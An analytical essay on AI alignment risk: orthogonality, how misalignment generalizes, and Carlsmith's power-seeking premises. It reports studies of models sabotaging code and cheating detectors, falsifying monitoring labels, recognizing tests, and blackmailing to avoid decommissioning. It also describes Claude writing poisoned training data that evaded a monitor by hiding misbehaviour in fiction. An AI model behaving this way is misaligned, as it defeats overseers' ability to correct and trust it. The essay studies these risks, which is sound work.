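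Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This supports the argument that many motives fit the same behavior. It also shows that developers can influence which of those motives a model acquires, so the outcome isn't left entirely to chance.

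More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to long simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests could already measure all ten problems, and an AI that only pretended to be honest might pass such tests.

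Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The more successful experiments are compatible with this, because the researchers tried many methods and reported which worked best. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt is an example of the poor generalization Lindsey describes. They also warn that they tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and that their methods may work less well on more capable ones.

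### Errors that follow a pattern

When training fails to instill the intended goal, the model's mistakes tend to be recognizably connected to its training data, though in principle it could learn any goal that fits its training. An early example is the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues described in 2022, which ran to the end of each level because the coin had always been there during training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a similar example of software that learns to recognize cows from pictures of cows in grassy fields and may then overlook a cow on sand.

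Language models can make broader mistakes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or praising Nazis. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

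In another version of the experiment, the users in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The code was the same, but the model didn't become hostile. In the earlier version, the model had apparently learned from what the code implied about its author. An author who secretly gives unsafe code to a user who wants safe code is probably careless or malicious, and the model generalized to other things such an author might say.

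These errors match a human idea of villainy, whereas a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would be much more likely to concern some meaningless pattern of symbols. This supports Heylighen's point that language models learn human values from their training text, though those include the values of villains.

The experiment doesn't show that the model had acquired a stable goal of harming people. Even on the selected questions, it answered normally about 80% of the time. The change can also be easy to undo. Researchers at OpenAI restored a model that had become misaligned in this way by training it on only a few hundred examples of good behavior.

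Other researchers have produced the effect with different kinds of data. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks like those Anthropic uses in training. When they later asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways. As in the security class result, permission changed what the behavior implied.

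Kutasov and colleagues found that context can also help good behavior spread. In some of their training examples, the model was told to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals but behaved well anyway. Training on these examples reduced misbehavior more than training on the same good behavior without the instruction, perhaps because the model learned to resist the pressure.

Developers can't always recognize harmful training data by reading it. In a follow-up to the work on flawed code, Betley and colleagues trained a model on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together pointed to Adolf Hitler, and the model took on a Hitler-like character. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude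 was allowed to practice against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play.

That experiment shows that such data can exist and can get past one kind of check. But Claude was searching for it, so we can infer little from the result about how often developers will create it by accident.

Models in ordinary use also make mistakes that look human. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes cases in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels that people use to monitor AIs, and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower may be unauthorized, but many people would consider the motive good, so an AI can depart from its developers' wishes for moral reasons as well as immoral ones.

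### Whether values change with scale

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives some evidence that larger language models have a different mix of values from smaller ones. If intelligence and goals were independent, the mix would be roughly the same. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an endangered species. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers, so that in every pair the model was more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score.

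More capable models gave more consistent answers. They less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can explain. Different models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable. Some of these preferences were clearly not what developers wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the lives of people from some countries much more than the lives of people from others.

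These results count against independence, but they don't show that intelligence causes models to share certain values. Large models learn from similar writing and go through similar training, which could explain the resemblance. An important weakness of the method is that it tests which of two sentences a model chooses, not how the model acts. A model forced to choose may produce a preference on the spot, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o would sacrifice anyone on the basis of those scores.

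*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, examines whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave incoherently. It separates errors into bias and variance. Suppose two archers shoot many arrows at a target. One always hits a point 10 centimeters to the left of the center, as if she were aiming at the wrong spot, so her errors are all bias. The other's arrows land all around the center, 10 centimeters away on average, so those errors are all variance. A model with a wrong goal should resemble the first archer.

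Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounted for a larger share of models' errors the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks but not on hard ones, where they were sometimes less coherent. This fits reasonably well with *Utility Engineering*, since choosing between two outcomes is an easy task compared with working for hours on a difficult project.

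Many failures of current AIs are therefore not evidence of bad goals. If an agent deletes the wrong file because it lost track of what it was doing, we learn nothing about its goals. But incoherence on hard tasks doesn't guarantee safety. If coherence depends on how hard a task is for the model, a much more capable AI could pursue a goal consistently through a project that is too hard for any current one.

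### From behavior to final goals

As far as we can judge from their behavior, current models have goals that are neither random nor reliably what developers intended. But good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed perfectly aligned, with a misbehavior rate of 0% in Anthropic's tests. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had also trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Such training may teach a model to recognize a test as well as to avoid blackmail, and we can't tell from the score alone which it has learned.

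The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed.

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods for examining a model's internal activity directly.

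Bad behavior can also be misleading about which goals training produced. In one version of the blackmail test, the model said its primary goal was to serve American interests, and that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could do nothing for those interests afterward. This reasoning is a clear case of instrumental convergence, but the model got the goal from the scenario, not from its training. The blackmail shows that training hadn't made the model averse enough to blackmail, but not that the model valued survival, or even American interests, for its own sake.

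After the training on good advice, the model considered the same option, using an engineer's affair as leverage, and rejected it. It reasoned that doing so would betray basic ethical principles, and that people should shut down an AI willing to do it. This could be the reasoning of a model that cares about ethics, or of one that has learned what such a model would write.

Asking models about their values doesn't establish which goals training gave them. Kutasov and colleagues asked models both what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and got different answers. They think this means the models don't fully identify with the character Anthropic has tried to give them. The answers differed even for Claude Opus 4.5, which did very well on most of Anthropic's alignment tests.

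Larger and more varied tests would help, up to a point. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many it would take to find out whether a model that meets its training requirements also meets others. They compare how badly the model violates the training requirements, on average, with how badly it violates requirements in general, scoring each from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 3,500 randomly drawn requirements, with ten examples of each, and a similar number of checks on the training requirements. That is feasible if testers can automate the work. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of situations testers can sample, which exclude those in which a superintelligence could safely ignore its makers.

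In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who defends a version of the counting argument for scheming, calls most current models pretty well aligned. He says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long and careful reflection and what an average human would want, he would probably choose Claude, though it would be close. He is still very worried about future systems.

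## What the risk argument needs besides orthogonality

An AI with a bad final goal won't necessarily cause disaster. The goal may give it no reason to seek power, or people may stop it in time. So replacing the orthogonality thesis with a claim about which goals are likely isn't enough. Someone who argues that AI endangers humanity also has to show that people will build very capable agents, that bad goals will lead those agents to seek power, that the agents will succeed, and that the result will be catastrophic.

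### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a probability for each of these steps. He considers AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These AIs also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which could happen without everyone dying.

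The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports their answers. Each figure below is the probability that a claim will be true by 2070 if all the claims above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
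|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AIs at an affordable cost. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed AIs seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 25% |
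| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith multiplies his six figures to get the probability that all the premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He calls the original numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

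Carlsmith's 5% covers only part of the danger from AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases without strong incentives, such as someone building a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity. He also leaves out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that an estimate for one kind of catastrophe is only part of the total. We must add the probability of reaching the same end by another route, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control, unless we have reason to think it is zero.

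### How much depends on alignment

Premise 3, the likelihood claim about goals, requires more than an AI with flawed goals. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a problem with its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity unless the AI also tries to gain or keep power, perhaps by resisting attempts to remove it from the grid.

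Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that wouldn't seek power in *any* physically possible situation. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and he is much less sure how difficult that is. Training that strongly discourages visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should expose many problems. But an AI might hide its intentions, or competition might tempt companies to deploy one they don't trust. An AI that behaves well only until deployment also has to know when it is in training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness as a separate claim that needs support.

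If we change only the figure for premise 3, the final probability changes in proportion:

| Premise 3 | Probability that all six premises are true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% |

These calculations probably understate how much depends on alignment, because someone who changes premise 3 has reason to change premises 4 and 5 as well. If misaligned AIs are easy to build by accident, they will probably be harder to detect and correct. Suppose a pessimist gives premises 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 80%, 80% and 60%, and an optimist gives them 10%, 40% and 20%. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, the total is about 19% for the pessimist and about 0.4% for the optimist.

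The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree about premise 3, but they disagree more about the last three premises, which concern whether people would contain misaligned AIs and whether losing power to them would be so bad. The superforecasters think alignment is more likely to be difficult than Carlsmith does, yet they put the overall risk at only 1%. (Multiplying their figures in the table gives about 0.2%.) On their figures, the first three premises have a 42% chance of all being true, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's. If those three are true, the chance that the other three are too is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith.

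Carlsmith thinks containment is far from hopeless. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of ending human control, and it could lead governments to ban some systems or cooperate in otherwise unthinkable ways. But he worries that AI might advance too fast for people to learn from such accidents, or that misaligned AIs might wait to seize power until they were likely to succeed.

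Carlsmith points out that the figures for premise 6 differ partly because people disagree about ethics. Some might not mind if wiser or happier AIs replaced us. Carlsmith doesn't claim that humans have a right to stay in charge forever, and says that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, but he objects to AIs forcing that future on people who haven't chosen it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many kinds of it could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

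### Where orthogonality still helps

The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for giving premise 3 a probability near zero, the belief that every highly intelligent AI must be good. It doesn't otherwise help decide whether the probability should be 1%, 40% or 80%. That depends on what training produces and what developers do.

It also removes a reason for doubting premise 6, namely that AIs that took power would use it well because all intelligent minds eventually come to share the right goals. Carlsmith rejects this reason. He argues that an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win or to reduce poverty as it became more intelligent, even after learning what people mean by "good". Müller and Cannon could object, as they do to other chess examples, that such a program isn't generally intelligent. In a footnote, Carlsmith acknowledges that intelligence and goals could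 be strongly correlated in practice even if Bostrom's thesis is true, a point he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

### From useful power to total power

Premises 4 and 5 rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks people use the term for three claims of very different strength:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
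- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is the easiest to defend. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Establishing Goal Pursuit requires considering everything an agent cares about, because something that helps with one goal may not be worth getting if it sets back the others.

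Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish because it also specifies *how much* power agents would seek. Thorstad pursues money, since he hopes to receive his salary every month, but very few people try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that people's ambitions depend on their opportunities, and most of us have few chances to gain great power easily. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An AI far more capable than its rivals might have such easy chances more often. This is a good reason not to assume that AIs would have modest ambitions just because most people do. But crossing a street harms no one, whereas Thorstad's example is about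 refusing to harm people when the reward is large and the risk is small. Whether AIs would refuse depends on how reliably training gives them similar scruples.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be stronger than the risk argument needs. Carlsmith's premise 4 is about *some* deployed AIs, not a wide range of them, and the combined effect of many AIs is enough to satisfy premise 5. Suppose developers deploy 1,000 different systems, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of trying to take over. Few would try, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. Real systems wouldn't be independent, since many would share a design, and a single system that tried would probably face opposition from the other 999. Defenders of the risk argument can therefore make a weaker claim about how many AIs would seek total power, but they then need a stronger argument that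 one or a few could succeed.

### The dilemma as a question about probability

Carlsmith's version of the risk argument avoids the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found in the word "intelligence". His premises specify the abilities an AI must have, which are broader than skill at one game but fall short of superiority to humans at everything. The AI has to understand that people could interfere with its plans and that power would help it, but it doesn't have to excel at ethics.

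But Müller and Cannon can still ask how *likely* it is that an agent able to outmaneuver humanity would also reflect on its goals and adopt better ones. For reflection to prevent a disaster, four things have to happen:

1. The AI reflects on its final goal before it does irreversible harm.
2. It concludes that another goal would be better.
3. It adopts that goal and acts on it.
4. The new goal is safe for people.

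Suppose Carlsmith's 5.1% does not account for this possibility. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, all four have about a 41% chance of happening, and the risk falls to about 3%. At 95% each, the chance of all four is about 81%, and the risk falls to about 1%. Even at 99% each, a risk of about 0.2% remains. These figures assume that the outcome depends on a single AI, or on several that either all reform or all fail to reform.

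The early steps are the most plausible. Häggström thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its goals, but he doubts the third step because an AI would normally judge a new goal by its current one. People sometimes revise their goals, but that is no reason to put the figure near 99% for an AI, especially when revision would mean giving up the chance to achieve its original goal.

The fourth step is also uncertain. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction is ethically the best outcome, and that these might persuade a superintelligence, though they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Reflection could also make a safe AI dangerous, because an AI that started out obedient might decide that obedience was a mistake, just as one that started out making paperclips might decide that paperclips were pointless. If reflection can overturn whatever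 goals training instills, developers can rely less on the good goals they instill.

Häggström takes a similar approach to the Moral Realism Tall Order, the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover objective moral truths and act on them. He thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk without eliminating it. If we gave it a 20% chance, and assumed that we would be completely safe if it were true, Carlsmith's risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 4.1%.

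A defender of Carlsmith's version therefore doesn't have to retreat to the possibility claim. They can admit that a capable AI might reflect and improve, and argue that this is too unlikely to make us safe. But if a critic asks why premise 3 should be as high as 40%, and they reply that intelligence can go with any goal, they repeat the mistake of inferring a probability from a possibility.

### How much probability counts as a risk

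Defenders sometimes reply that they don't have to show that disaster is likely. A 1% chance of a crash would keep passengers off a plane, and this risk is to all of humanity. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, say the possible loss is large enough to make the risk worth investigating, and to justify discussing it even if it is very unlikely.

This reply is correct, but it still needs a probability, and the orthogonality thesis can't supply even a small one. If the mere possibility of an AI with a terrible goal were enough to justify precautions, we would also have to take precautions against every imaginable disaster, including opposite disasters that called for opposite precautions. Häggström says he isn't making an argument like Pascal's Wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. He relies on his estimate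 that the risk is near 10%.

How high the risk must be to justify action also depends on the action. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and some measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 1.3%, the measure saves about 10 million lives on average. If it is 10.3%, it saves about 82 million. Either number would easily justify spending a few billion dollars on research. But if the measure is a long pause in AI development that causes 30 million deaths by delaying new medicines, it is worthwhile only at the higher risk.

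So whether premise 3 has a probability of 10% or 80% may not matter for precautions with small downsides, but it can matter a great deal for those with large ones. The calculation leaves out future generations. Longtermists, who think improving the distant future is a key moral priority, would count far more than 8 billion lives and might support the pause even at 1.3%.

Even a 1% chance of disaster would be bad enough that it may justify many of the same policies as near-certain disaster, but that doesn't support a forecast that disaster is nearly certain.

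### Who has to prove what

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will wipe out humanity. Many people in the industry instead give a best guess, which they call p(doom). Because nobody can settle the number, each side has an incentive to treat its own view as the default and demand proof from the other.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who are worried. He mentions Britain's 2023 international summit, a bill that California's legislature passed, and over $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on existential risks. He thinks this much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, because the money and attention could instead go to problems such as poverty and global health.

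In a 2021 comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger argued that the burden of proof falls on optimists. He observed that putting the risk of disaster at 5% means being 95% confident that it won't happen, which is a bold claim if, as he thought, a naive extrapolation would predict disaster.

Bensinger is right that the 95% needs support too. But much of it comes from doubts that people will build these AIs by 2070, not from confidence that they would be safe. Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of 7.9% if premise 1 is true, and 9.9% if premises 1 and 2 are both true. He is therefore about 90% confident that we would avoid this kind of disaster even in a world with powerful AIs and strong incentives to build them, and an optimist should have to defend that claim.

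The form of the argument can also make one side's view look like the default. If disaster requires six things to happen, and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of disaster is 53%. If safety instead requires six things with the same chances, the probability of disaster is 47%. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 90% will therefore tend to find whichever outcome they break into steps surprisingly unlikely. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and that asking how catastrophe would happen may have biased the estimates downward.

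Carlsmith agrees that long arguments can have this effect, but replies that a short one can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also broke survival, rather than disaster, into steps and got about the same answer. He admits this is a weak check, since he already knew his earlier figures.

It makes more sense to assign the burden of proof according to what people want to do. Someone who wants to ban a technology should have evidence that it is dangerous, and a company that wants to release a powerful AI should have evidence that it is safe, just as a drug company has to test a new medicine before selling it. Neither can meet that burden just by showing that the other's argument is weak. Even if Thorstad has refuted the best arguments for a high probability, he hasn't shown that the probability is low.
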